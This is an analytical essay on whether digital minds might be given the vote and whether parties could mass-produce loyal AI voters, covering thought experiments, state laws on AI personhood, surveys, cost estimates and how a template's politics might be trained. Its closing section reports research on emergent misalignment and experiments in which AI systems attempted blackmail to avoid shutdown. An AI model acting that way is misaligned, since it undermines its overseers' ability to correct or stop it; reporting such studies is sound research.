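# Mass-produced digital voters and the partisan arms race to create them

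## The worry and the ideas behind it

A digital mind is an AI system or emulated human brain that runs on computer hardware and might have interests of its own. No country lets digital minds vote today. If one did, and if copying them were cheap, a political party could gain votes by creating new voters instead of persuading existing ones, and its rivals would have reason to do the same. Philosophers and lawyers have written about this prospect mostly in short passages and through thought experiments, since there are no real cases to observe yet.

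The science fiction writer Eric James Stone describes one such case in *Voting Rights and Reproductive Rights for Artificial Intelligences*. He supposes that US law treats a self-aware AI as a person, with the rights of a natural-born citizen if somebody first switched it on in the United States. It may register to vote after eighteen years and run for president at thirty-five. He also supposes that courts would strike down any limit on how many offspring an AI may have, as they would a limit for people of one race. A seventeen-year-old AI that wants to be president then makes 250,000,000 copies of itself, each legally a person, and waits eighteen years. By then it is old enough to run and the copies are old enough to vote, so it wins even if every eligible human votes against it.

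The story has gaps. Americans choose a president state by state through the Electoral College, so the copies would have to live in the right states, though software could presumably move more easily than people. Stone concedes that the copies would diverge somewhat over the years but assumes their personalities would stay similar enough for them to vote the same way. The only delay in the story is the eighteen-year wait to vote, which comes from a voting age that legislators set with human children in mind.

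Stone calls the case extreme but adds that other AIs might multiply in huge numbers to vote against the ambitious one. This is the idea of a creation race, in which each party makes more voters because the other does or might. He does not pursue it. For his purposes, humans have already lost, because they are an irrelevant minority whichever AI wins.

### Moral status and the right to vote

Stone moves from personhood to the right to vote in a single step that is easy to miss. To have moral status is to matter for one's own sake, so that others have reasons to consider one's interests. The franchise is the right to vote in public elections, together with the rules on who holds it. People often have moral status without the right to vote. A six-year-old has moral status, but no country lets her vote. A tourist has as much moral status as the citizens around him but can't vote in their elections.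 Voters don't need moral status either. Member states vote in the United Nations General Assembly, though nobody thinks that a state can suffer.

The rule of one person, one vote gives every member of the electorate a vote of equal weight, but it doesn't define who belongs to the electorate. A country could therefore accept that digital minds matter morally, keep the rule, and still have to decide whether any digital mind may vote.

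In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, suggest two principles against unfair discrimination. If two minds function alike and have the same experiences, they have the same moral status, even if they are made of different materials or came to exist in different ways. On this view, a copy matters as much as the original. But Bostrom and Shulman deny that equal status always calls for equal treatment. If someone illegally mass-replicates a mind, for example, they think society might give the copies less political power than similar minds that came about in another way, both to weaken the incentive to make such copies and to limit the consequences if they are made.

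This justification is odd from the copy's point of view. The copy did not break the law, yet it would have less power in order to deter people like its maker and limit the effects of what the maker did. *Propositions* does not address whether that is fair. The example does show that someone can believe digital minds have full moral status without accepting that each must have an equal vote.

Moral status is still relevant, since hardly anyone would propose giving software the vote unless they thought it might have moral status. If a digital mind lives under a country's laws, understands its politics and has interests at stake, there must be a reason to refuse it the vote. "It is made of silicon" will not satisfy anyone who accepts that the material of a mind makes no difference to its moral status.

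### How the worry developed

In *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, Calo (2015) put the problem in legal terms and called it the "Copy or Vote Paradox". Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, starts with a scenario from another legal scholar, James Boyle, in which an AI announces that it has become self-aware and nobody can discredit the claim. Calo's AI has also read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, the 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation "one of the basic civil rights of man". Copying is the only way it knows to reproduce, so it claims a right to copy itself. The copies then ask to be counted for representation in Congress, and eventually ask for the vote.

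Calo thinks granting all this to beings that can copy themselves indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government. He asks which right the law should take away, the right to copy or the right to participate, but leaves the question open.

In the United States, withholding the vote from the copies might not fully solve the problem, because they could seek recognition as persons first. The Fourteenth Amendment apportions seats in the House of Representatives by the number of persons in each state, including children and foreign residents who cannot vote. If the copies counted as persons for this purpose, a state that hosted enough of them would gain seats before any copy had cast a ballot.

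Calo spends one paragraph of a long article about robots on the paradox, to show why he is setting conscious machines aside. He saw little reason to expect human-like AI in the foreseeable future, and he complained that scholars who did write about it picked out whichever single question they could handle. He made that forecast in 2015, and the dilemma does not depend on it. The Washington Times (2015) repeated the question on 26 July of that year, in slightly different words and without his doubts. On 8 September 2017, The Boston Globe (2017) quoted a more vivid version, in which Calo asked what would happen if an AI could make 10 million versions of itself every second, and whether they would all get a vote. At that rate, Stone's 250,000,000 voters would take twenty-five seconds to make. Calo's point was that the US Constitution rests on biological assumptions about people who are born,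 grow old and die.

In these versions the trouble starts with a machine that claims its rights. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) focuses instead on whoever pays for the copies, and compares digital minds to humans with similar powers to reproduce. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, Shulman and Bostrom think societies would restrict reproduction, perhaps with bonds or quotas, because otherwise the welfare system would soon go bankrupt. If people could make any number of exact duplicates of themselves, Shulman and Bostrom would expect constitutional changes, such as making the creator share a vote with the copies, to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, similar rules may be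 acceptable for digital minds that have them.

The analogy is meant to test for bias against machines, and it is a fair test. It is weaker as a prediction, because it shows that a sensible society would want to adjust its constitution but not whether parties already gaining from the clones would allow it.

The same text raises a related worry that is easily confused with the one about clones. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Calo, observe that democratic principles would entitle a huge digital majority to political control, including control over property rights and transfer payments. This could happen without anyone buying votes, and humans would be outnumbered even if the digital minds disagreed among themselves about everything.

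*Propositions* gives the most compact statement of the problem. Bostrom and Shulman hold that once it is possible to "mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause", society must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. They make this claim in a single bullet point, without a separate argument for it. It comes under a broader observation that AI reproduction could be rapid, cheap and industrial, which would make problems urgent that human populations meet slowly or never. A neighbouring bullet applies this observation to a universal basic income, which would need limits on reproduction in the short run instead of the very long run. Bostrom and Shulman offer the entire list "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse it with confidence.

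Shulman and Bostrom developed the two texts over the same period. A link to draft 1.1 of *Sharing the World* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 December 2020, and draft 1.8 is also dated 2020. The finished chapter appeared in 2021 in the Oxford volume *Rethinking Moral Status* (pp. 306–326). The first draft of *Propositions* is also from 2020. Version 1.10 followed in 2022 and version 1.21 in 2023, which Bostrom and Shulman label as forthcoming in 2025 in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art*. The either-or claim is therefore best cited as coming from a 2023 working version of a document begun in 2020.

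How much the claim rules out depends on what counts as modifying one-person-one-vote democracy. A country that barred all digital minds from voting could insist that it had changed nothing, since each member of the electorate would still have one equal vote. Someone who regards digital minds as persons would answer that excluding them breaks the rule. "Regulate" is also broad, since a law could cap the number of minds anyone makes or only forbid makers to build in a party allegiance.

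The two options look like Calo's, but here a political party is creating the voters. Calo's AI wants to copy itself, and stopping it may mean denying it a civil right. A party that orders a million minds from a data centre is not procreating in any sense the court meant in *Skinner*, so regulating the party looks much easier to defend.

### Three conditions

A party can gain from making voters only if each new mind gets an equal vote, new minds are cheap to create, and somebody can design their loyalty. The earlier statements of the worry do not all assume all three conditions, which is one reason it can seem to differ from one author to the next.

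Copies would give a party electoral power if each had an equal vote. Without the vote, a million digital supporters could still write leaflets, run a campaign office or earn money for the party, which might matter a great deal, but they could not decide an election by their numbers alone. Giving copies reduced votes would also limit this advantage, though less than denying them the vote. If a thousand copies shared one vote, making a second thousand would gain the party very little.

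Cheap creation is the ability to add one more mind that qualifies to vote, quickly and at a cost that is small compared with the value of its vote. A copy that takes a second to make but has to wait eighteen years for a ballot is not cheap in this sense if somebody must pay to run it all that time, and a party worried about next year's election has no use for it. Stone's candidate gets around this only by being willing to wait a long time.

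A digital voter can also be loyal, meaning that its support for one party can be predicted with near certainty because of how it was made. The obvious way to make loyal voters is to copy a template, the trained or scanned mind from which the copies come. All the minds copied from one template form a copy group. If the template supports the party, the copies start out supporting it too. Bostrom and Shulman add an important restriction. They say that AIs with "non-indexical" goals, which do not refer to the AI itself, can be copied to yield a population with identical motives. The copies also provide plenty of data for predicting what each of them will do.

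This seems to weaken Stone's story, because his AI wants *itself* to be president. Each exact copy would presumably want the presidency for itself too, so the 250,000,000 copies could be rivals rather than supporters. A template that wants a particular party to win, whoever leads it, avoids the problem.

If the loyalty condition fails but the others hold, something like the worry about a digital majority remains. Calo never says how his copies would vote, and he doesn't need to, because their numbers alone would break the system he describes. But a party has no reason to pay for voters who might support its opponent. Designed loyalty gives it that reason, and of these statements, only the sentence in *Propositions* explicitly includes it.

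### Fake accounts, persuasion and fraud

Most current discussion about AI and elections concerns problems other than digital voters, such as fake accounts. A person who runs thousands of fake accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular, but the accounts can't vote, so the operator still has to deceive real voters.

AI that informs or persuades also affects voters who already exist. The New Republic, drawing on a New York Times story of 4 July, describes Americans asking the chatbot Claude for help with their ballots in the 2026 elections. A Californian uploaded his ballot and narrowed his choice for governor to two Democrats. A man in Baltimore cut his research from about twenty hours to one. A chatbot that leaned towards one party could shift many votes at once, which would be a serious problem, but it would not change the size of the electorate.

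Deceiving people about voting procedure may even reduce the number of votes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes robocalls during the 2020 presidential primary in Texas that told people voting would take place a day later than it did. A hypothetical case in The Fulcrum comes closer to a digital voter. In it, a state lets an AI agent cast a citizen's ballot, and the agent's developers argue that the agent and the voter are the same. Even if a court agreed, there would still be one citizen and one vote, because the argument depends on the agent not being a separate person, as a digital voter would have to be.

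Ballot fraud is the closest comparison, because it also adds votes to the count. But those votes are unlawful, so officials can find the false registrations, remove them and count again. A perfect audit of Stone's election would find 250,000,001 properly registered AI voters. Requiring every voter to prove that a real and distinct mind is behind the registration wouldn't help either, because each copy could prove it, although this is a promising defence against fake accounts.

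Fraud could still be hard to distinguish from lawful creation in practice. A party might commit fraud by registering programs that only imitate a qualifying mind and have no interests of their own to represent. An electoral authority could treat this as fraud only if it could tell those programs from qualifying minds.

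## Whether digital minds would be given the vote

No known jurisdiction allows an AI to vote. Legislators have rarely needed to exclude machines by name, because election law generally gives the vote to citizens above a certain age, and everyone has assumed that citizens are human. A party that wanted digital voters would have to change the law or persuade a court that existing law covers them.

### State bans on AI personhood

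American states have so far moved in the opposite direction. Since 2022 at least four have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, the standing to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Idaho's law came first and says that artificial intelligence "shall not be granted personhood", nor shall nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements" (*Idaho Legislation*). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that North Dakota and Utah followed, and lists bills in several other states.

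Tennessee is the latest state to exclude AI from its legal definition of a person. Its House voted 93 to 2 and its Senate 26 to 6 to exclude AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the word "person" in the state code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The law firm Orrick says the law took effect on 23 April 2026. The Oklahoma House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but the bill died on 14 May, according to BillTrack50's *HB3546*. Both House margins required votes from both parties.

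| State | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | No personhood for AI | Enacted 2022 |
| North Dakota | No personhood for AI | Enacted 2023 |
| Utah | No personhood for AI | Enacted 2024 |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code excludes AI | Enacted April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | No personhood for AI | Died May 2026 |
| Ohio, Missouri | AI declared nonsentient, no personhood | Listed as pending, June 2026 |
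| South Carolina, Washington | No personhood for AI and other nonhuman things | Listed as pending, June 2026 |

Idaho's statute denying legal personhood to AI doesn't mention voting, but it would probably keep an AI off the electoral roll. Voters normally have to be citizens, and it is hard to see how a court could find that something is a citizen but not a person. Lifting the ban would not give an AI the vote, though, because legal personhood doesn't guarantee it. The statute preserves the personhood of companies and municipalities, and companies ordinarily can't vote in public elections.

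The bills' sponsors were mostly concerned with problems other than AI systems voting. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) describes the Ohio bill as an attempt to stop people from using "the AI did it" as a legal defence. According to Fox News, the Missouri bill would keep AI systems from marrying, owning property or holding corporate roles. Washington's bill came three months after voters in one city gave a river legal rights, and it lists AI alongside atmospheric gases and the weather. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) does mention elections, but the worry is about chatbots as candidates.

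The lopsided votes show that few legislators in these states support AI rights. They are weaker evidence of what the same legislators would do if a digital mind had a serious claim to interests of its own, because no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory, according to The Regulatory Review. Some legislators would probably remain opposed even with stronger evidence of AI consciousness. Asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the Ohio sponsor answered that humans bear God's image.

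The bans are also weaker obstacles to a determined party than they look. They are ordinary statutes, so a later majority can repeal them, even though, as The Regulatory Review complains, none has a sunset clause that would make it lapse unless legislators renewed it. While in force, they mainly restrain the state's own judges and officials, who might otherwise extend personhood without asking the legislature. Even that restraint is in dispute in Utah, where the Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers. Legislatures can also extend personhood themselves. According to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, the states that have denied it to AI have also declared embryos to be people.

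### How much public support to expect

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about how society might respond to digital minds. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, seven professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. For the questions about public attitudes, they told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

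Fifty participants answered each of the three most relevant questions. Their median estimate was that 50% of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds ten years after the first one appeared. For civil rights beyond that protection, the median was 30%, and only a tenth of participants expected majority support. Participants also gave a median 37.5% chance that digital-mind rights would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics within those ten years, but they disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers spanning almost 59 percentage points.

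The civil-rights question used self-ownership as its example and did not mention voting, nor do any of the survey's section headings. Support for giving digital minds the vote would probably be lower than 30%, because it would dilute every existing citizen's vote, whereas self-ownership takes something only from whoever owns the mind. Some participants said more generally that people may resist rights that threaten the existing distribution of power.

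The forecasts are also conditional on digital minds being created. When Caviola and Saad asked separately about timing, the median probability of any digital mind by 2040 was only 40%. They warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. If even this group expects only a minority to support civil rights for digital minds a decade after the first one, digital minds seem very unlikely to get the vote before the 2040s. The survey is much less informative about what happens later.

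A 30% minority can still be politically powerful if it is concentrated in one party. Suppose two parties have equal support and everyone who favours civil rights for digital minds backs the same one. That 30% of citizens would be 60% of the party's supporters, enough to win most internal policy arguments. Whether opinion would divide like this is unknown. Some participants thought the political left might eventually support these rights but would hesitate at first, because it tends to distrust the technology industry.

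Direct evidence about the public is thinner. In a 2024 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman cited a Sentience Institute poll. He recalled that roughly 84% of respondents said AIs should be subservient to humanity and about 75% said AIs should not be tortured. Both statements were broad, and neither was about voting. The two views are consistent, and Shulman compares them to attitudes towards animals, whose interests most people rank below their own without approving of cruelty.

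He also remarks that people's answers about AI minds vary with the question, because they have not thought about the subject enough to hold firm views. A question about "AI" in general probably makes people think of a chatbot. They might answer differently about a neighbour's digital father who still remembers their name. Americans seem to regard such minds as possible. Caviola and Saad cite another survey in which the median estimate, among both the US public and AI researchers, was that AI with subjective experience is as likely as not to exist by 2050.

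### Minds that ask for equality

Some digital minds might demand the vote themselves. Shulman's main example is an imitation of someone who has died. A family could train an AI on photographs, videos and interviews with relatives, or the person could help while still alive by answering the questions that would most improve the likeness. Shulman argues that if his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, became software, Wiblin would not decide that he had lost his claim to moral and political equality. An accurate imitation of Wiblin would make the same claim, because caring about equality is part of what it would have to imitate.

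Companion AIs could reach the same point through the market. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that millions of people already spent hours a day with the characters on one chatbot service, even though the characters had no lasting memory. If users prefer companions that seem fully human, and companies train companions on users' approval, some companions may come to insist on their independence because customers like it. Their insistence would not prove that they were sincere, since a chatbot can produce a moving speech about freedom in response to one prompt and deny having any feelings in response to another.

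These minds would start with human allies, who matter more in politics than the minds' own eloquence. An imitation of a dead man may have the support of his widow and children, who can vote. Someone who spends every evening with an AI companion may also care about its legal status. Companies could try to prevent this by training their systems never to ask for rights, and Shulman observes that developers have already trained chatbots to deny having feelings or desires. A company selling imitations of the dead would find this harder to do without spoiling the product.

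This route does not require a partisan plan. The first minds to ask for the vote might have political opinions as varied as those of the humans they resemble. But legislators would have to decide which minds qualify, and a rule based only on mental abilities could also admit a party's mass-produced minds. A narrower rule could admit only one digital successor for each dead citizen. That would add far fewer votes, but the companions would still be unable to vote.

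### Rights that humans grant voluntarily

Humans might also extend rights because they become convinced that digital minds have moral status, without much pressure from the minds themselves. This would probably happen in stages. A legislature might first prohibit cruelty to digital minds, then allow them to own property and make contracts, and only later consider the vote. Participants in the survey by Caviola and Saad pointed out that protection from harm has often come before civil rights in human history.

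Some of the stages could happen for practical reasons. States treat companies as legal persons because it is useful to sue them and trade with them, and a state might do the same for AI agents whether or not they have moral status. A court could also decide that "person" in an existing law covers a digital mind before any legislature had debated the matter. These changes would not give digital minds the vote, but they would give them money, lawyers and a recognised position from which to ask for more, all of which the state would find awkward to take back.

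According to *Why digital minds could be a big deal*, even substantial protections for digital minds are hard to imagine at present, but the political climate could change quickly. A dramatic incident, advocacy by the leading AI companies, or large-scale AI persuasion might change it. People are presumably easier to persuade if they believe the system talking to them deserves moral consideration, so AI built to persuade for quite different purposes could end up arguing that it does. Once the law protected some systems, the unprotected ones would have a reason to argue for protection too.

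However, voters could be wary of giving digital minds equal votes, because the danger is easy to explain. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman makes a similar argument about a basic income shared with AIs that can copy themselves. He thinks humans, warned by AI advisers, would foresee the problem and refuse to set up such a system. The argument is persuasive about electorates as a whole, but less so about a governing party that understands the warning and expects to benefit.

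### A party that expects to gain

Parties have extended the vote to groups they expected to support them, and a party might do the same for digital minds. But in a two-party contest, the other party would have to make up elsewhere any lead its opponent gained among the new voters. If both parties can see from polls which of them digital minds would favor, the other has good reason to block the change.

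The other party might agree to give digital minds the vote if it expected to win most of their votes. Both parties can be optimistic while nobody knows what digital minds think about issues such as taxes, but that uncertainty may not last long, because digital minds should be easy to poll. The other party might also agree in exchange for some other reform, or on moral grounds. It might even agree because it expects to manufacture voters of its own, but that is a poor reason, since both parties could then spend a great deal of money without changing the balance between them.

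If a human group is going to get the vote anyway, a party also has a reason not to oppose the reform, because the new voters may remember who was against them. This reason disappears if the new voters are designed to be loyal to the party's rival, since it could never have won them over. The party's consent is therefore much more plausible while digital minds are politically mixed than after its rival has started to order them in bulk.

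The most plausible path to mass-produced voters may begin with a grant of voting rights that both parties support. They enfranchise a modest number of digital companions and imitations of relatives, for reasons that seem decent at the time. The law sets no limit on numbers because nobody is yet making voters on purpose. Years later, one party notices that any mind with the right abilities qualifies, so it can have new voters made without its rival's consent.

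Whether digital minds would get the vote depends heavily on whether one party can change the franchise alone. In the United Kingdom, a government with a simple majority in the House of Commons can usually get such a law through Parliament. The Scottish Parliament needs a two-thirds majority to change who may vote in its own elections, so the opposition could normally block the change. In the United States, the states set most voter qualifications within limits imposed by the Constitution and federal law. A party that controlled one state could try to admit digital minds to state elections, including elections for the state legislature, which in many states draws congressional districts. Admitting them to federal elections would be harder, because federal law bars noncitizens from voting in those elections and a state cannot make anyone a US citizen.

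A unilateral grant could be difficult to reverse, because the other party would first have to win an election in which the new voters took part. The governing party would still have to worry about a backlash among humans, particularly if an election came before the digital minds had registered. If it were giving the vote to a human group, it would have to weigh that backlash against a fairly predictable number of new votes, but if digital minds were cheap to create, it could estimate how many human votes it would lose and order enough digital voters to replace them.

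Suppose 100 million humans vote and the governing party would normally win by 52 million to 48 million. If giving digital minds the vote drives three million of its supporters to the other side, it would lose by two million among humans. Slightly more than two million digital voters who all supported it would restore its lead. If they favoured it by only 60 to 40, each hundred would add a net twenty votes, and it would need more than ten million of them. The party's incentive to grant the vote therefore depends heavily on how reliably it can predict how the new voters will vote.

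## What it takes to make loyal digital voters

If a country gave digital minds the vote, a party that wanted digital voters would still have to build or buy a template mind, shape its political motives, copy it, keep the copies running until the law let them register, and then rely on them to vote as intended. No real cases exist, so any cost estimate has to rely on forecasts and invented figures. The nearest evidence about loyalty comes from language models, the AI systems behind today's chatbots, but these may not resemble the minds a party would need.

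### What counts as one voter

Officials who register humans can count bodies, but software is harder to count. Suppose a company runs one language model on a thousand machines, and it is holding a million conversations, all in the character of a campaign volunteer called Rosa. That could be one voter, a thousand, or a million.

Philosophers call this the individuation problem, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the main answers. The mind could be the model, meaning the network's design and the numbers training has fixed in it. It could be a physical instance, which is a machine running the model, or a virtual instance, which is the model taking part in one conversation, whichever machines run it. Or it could be a thread, which also follows one conversation but continues if the company switches models partway through. Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates of their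 own, which depend on the persona, or character, the model adopts.

| What counts as the mind | Voters in the example |
|---|---|
| The model | 1 |
| A machine running the model | 1,000 |
| The model in one conversation | 1,000,000 |
| A thread of conversation | 1,000,000 |
| Rosa's character across the whole model | 1 |

The model is a poor answer because it never changes during a conversation, and it behaves so differently from one conversation to the next that it hardly has a single set of beliefs or desires. The machines are also a poor answer because they don't match the conversations. One machine may serve many users at once, and a company may process one user's successive messages in New York, Texas and California. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers therefore argues that people who chat with a language model are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory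 of that conversation.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) points out that if such entities were conscious, one widely used model might contain a separate candidate for moral status in every active conversation. An electoral authority could not count voters this way, because anyone could then create a voter by opening a chat window.

Researchers also disagree about whether anything in a conversation lasts long enough to hold a vote. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that too little connects one step with the next for a mind to persist through them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal information about every earlier token. When Llama 3 70B reaches its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 separate links to the 100 tokens before it, and they estimate that the leading systems are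 at least 20 times the size of that model. This is a good reply for a single conversation, but a weaker one for a voter who must wait three years to register, because stored memories would probably provide most of the connection between one year and the next.

Even if each copy lasts, it might not be a new person. Shulman and Bostrom allow in a footnote that an exact copy could be another instance of the person it was copied from. On that view, the million Rosas would be one citizen. Bostrom and Shulman also hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience. That matters for welfare but doesn't settle who gets a vote, since one person could perhaps have two experiences at once.

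Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) face the same difficulty in deciding whom to punish. They imagine an AI agent that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection, and ask whether the law should count one agent or eighteen. They argue that the law should identify stable actors with distinct and coherent goals. If officials applied that test to voters, making its copies loyal would hurt a party, because copies with identical goals look more like one actor than many. *How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, run by AIs and owned by humans, that courts could sue. This would not help officials count voters, since a party could presumably set up as many companies as it liked.

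People who know a particular digital mind may care mostly about its character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) suggests that continuity of character may matter independently of whether whatever has that character stays the same. A widow would probably say that the digital imitation of her husband was still the same voter even after a software update replaced the whole model.

A workable electoral law would probably register lasting characters, each with its own memory and record. This would be an administrative choice, like setting the voting age at eighteen, and would not settle the philosophical question. The party would then have to maintain its copies as separate characters for as long as the law required.

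### How many digital minds there could be

Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, published by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in January 2026, treats an AI system as a digital mind if it shows enough of five observable traits: stable goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the ability to learn and change, and general intelligence. The system need not be conscious. If one model plays a hundred virtual friends, Shiller aims to count a hundred minds, since that is how many the users would see.

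He makes two separate estimates. For the first, he goes through possible uses of digital minds, including virtual friends, tutors, robots, military drones and the inhabitants of simulated worlds. For each use, he estimates when a viable product might appear, how many customers it could have and how quickly they would adopt it, then adds up the results.

For the second estimate, Shiller projects how many arithmetic operations per second all the world's AI chips could perform, assumes that digital minds will use some fraction of that capacity, and divides by what one mind needs. In his moderate scenario, the chips could perform about 3.25 × 10²⁵ operations per second in 2050. If 0.01% of that capacity went to digital minds and each needed 1.4 × 10¹² operations per second, his estimate for a small language model from 2023, the chips could run about 2.3 billion minds at once. If each needed 10¹⁵,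 his figure for a human brain, the chips could run only about 3.3 million.

| Year | Based on uses, median | Based on uses, high | Based on chips, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million |
| 2040 | 561 million | 43 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion |

The chip column uses the small language model and the 0.01% share, and its fairly close agreement with the medians depends heavily on those choices. The high column adds up the upper limits for every use, as though all of them became hugely popular at once. Shiller is more cautious in his abstract than in his table, writing that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude.

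Shiller thinks demand for digital minds will probably run out before computing power does, because people can only use so many virtual friends. His projections suggest that a lack of hardware would not stop a party either. Forty million minds running day and night would need 4 × 10²² operations per second if each used as much computing power as a human brain. That is about three times the total capacity his projections start from in 2025, but only about half a percent of the capacity he projects for 2035 in his moderate scenario. If each mind used only as much as the small language model, all forty million would need less than a thousandth of one percent of the 2035 capacity.

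The study does not forecast how many digital voters a party would order, and its model of demand would miss most of them. Shiller excludes minds that are created but hardly used, such as those in a million drones that a military builds and mostly never switches on. A digital voter could be similar, since the party needs it for one task every few years. Shiller also notes that unregulated autonomous AIs might reproduce in very large numbers, which his model doesn't capture. And a party's demand for votes isn't limited the way a person's demand for friends is, at least until the party is confident of winning.

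### What one voter would cost

The cost per voter is everything a party pays to bring one more loyal mind to the point where it may vote. A simple formula gives the average:

**cost per voter = F/n + rT + q**

Here F is the cost of the template and n is the number of copies that share it. Each copy costs r to run for a year and must wait T years before it may vote. The state may also charge a creation fee, q.

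Suppose, using invented figures, that a template costs $40 million and the party makes 40 million copies, each of which costs $33 a year to run. If the qualifying period is three years and there is no fee, each voter costs $100 ($1 for the template and $99 for running the copy), and the whole operation costs $4 billion. If the qualifying period is eighteen years, each voter costs $595 and the operation costs $23.8 billion.

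The cost of the template matters little when the party makes many copies. In the example, a template that cost a hundred times as much, $4 billion, would raise the cost per voter from $100 to $199. But a party that wanted just 40,000 voters for a close regional election would pay $1,000 per voter for the original template, unless it could rent one built by someone else. For a party that already has a template and is deciding whether to make a few more voters, the relevant figure is the cost of each additional voter, which is rT + q, or $99 in the example.

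The $33 figure is within the range of possible costs, but it isn't a forecast, and it is hard to say how realistic it is. Shiller gives the speed and power consumption of a recent Nvidia chip and puts electricity at about $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. On those figures, a mind needing as much computing power as a human brain would use about $390 of electricity a year, while one needing as much as the small language model would use about 55 cents' worth. Both calculations assume the chip runs at peak speed all year, and neither includes the price of the chip.

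Running costs could also fall during the wait. Shiller reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 30% a year. If running costs fell in line with that improvement for eighteen years, the wait would cost the party about $142 per voter, compared with $594 under the simple formula. Eighteen years is a long time for such a trend to last, however.

The formula also covers only a voter's first election. If elections take place every four years, keeping a voter running until the next one costs $132. Deleting it and making a replacement a year later costs $99, because the replacement needs only three years to qualify. A party that cared only about money would delete its voters after every election. Shulman and Bostrom expect similar economic pressure on digital workers, whose owners could save money by erasing obsolete minds and running newer ones on the same hardware. If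 these minds have moral status, deleting them would be much more serious than a cost-saving measure. The prospect of deletion would also give digital voters a reason to be disloyal, since they might prefer a party that promised to keep them running.

### Time spent switched off

The result depends heavily on how the law measures T. If it counts calendar time from the moment of creation, whether or not the mind is running, the party can make its copies, switch them off and start them again shortly before the election. Even an eighteen-year wait then costs little more than storage. If the copies are identical and none of them is running, the party needs to store only one file and a list of forty million names, and it would be hard to maintain that forty million minds had been waiting.

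The law could count only the time a mind spends running. This would restore the cost for the party, but it would disadvantage minds that humans created for other reasons. Shiller assumes that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week, so it would take about eighty-four years to accumulate three years of running time. A party could run its own voters continuously and register them after three years.

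A third possibility is to count subjective time, the time that passes from the mind's own point of view. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, and they regard subjective time as the right measure of what a mind gains from a longer life. At a thousand times human speed, eighteen subjective years would pass in less than a week. Running a mind faster takes more hardware, so the party would not necessarily save money. They cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that the cost would at first rise nearly in proportion to speed. If so, the eighteen years would still cost roughly $594, but the party could begin after the campaign had started.

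Counting time spent switched off therefore removes most of the cost but keeps the delay. If only subjective time counts, most of the cost remains but there is no delay. A legislature that wanted to impose both the cost and the delay would have to require years of operation at roughly human speed, and it would need a way to check that the minds had actually been running.

### Giving a template its politics

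Companies already give their language models something like a character. A model trained on large amounts of text can play many characters, and the company then trains it further so that it normally behaves as a helpful assistant. Beckmann and Butlin mention Anthropic, which bases this training of its model, Claude, on a written constitution that describes a character and a set of values. A party could write a constitution describing a devoted supporter and train a template in the same way.

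A party would have to decide whether the template should be loyal to its policies or to the party itself. A template that supports low taxes might desert the party if it raised them, so loyalty to the party would be more dependable. But a voter who supported a party whatever it did would be hard to present as an independent citizen, and it is unclear whether such a vote deserves any weight.

Some experiments suggest that a little training can change a model's character a great deal. Researchers fine-tuned models, or trained them further, on a narrow task such as writing insecure computer code. The models then behaved like a coherent "evil" character in conversations that had nothing to do with code, a result called emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin connect it with research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits.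 Fine-tuning apparently moved the models along such directions, so many kinds of behaviour changed together.

This result suggests that a party might not have to teach its template a position on every issue. Examples about a few issues might be enough to bring out a partisan with predictable opinions on the rest. But training for loyalty could also bring out traits the party didn't want, and somebody else could perhaps undo the loyalty with equally little training. The evidence is indirect, since insecure code is very different from party politics. A villainous character may also be unusually easy to bring out, because fiction contains so many villains.

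Bostrom and Shulman predict that people will eventually be able to get highly aligned agents by engineering and inspecting AIs' motives, but they don't say when or how. Arbel and colleagues are less optimistic about present systems. They say that an AI's goals come from its training, instructions, users' requests and accumulated memories, and that no human fully controls or observes this mixture. They also cite experiments in which AI systems, under some conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

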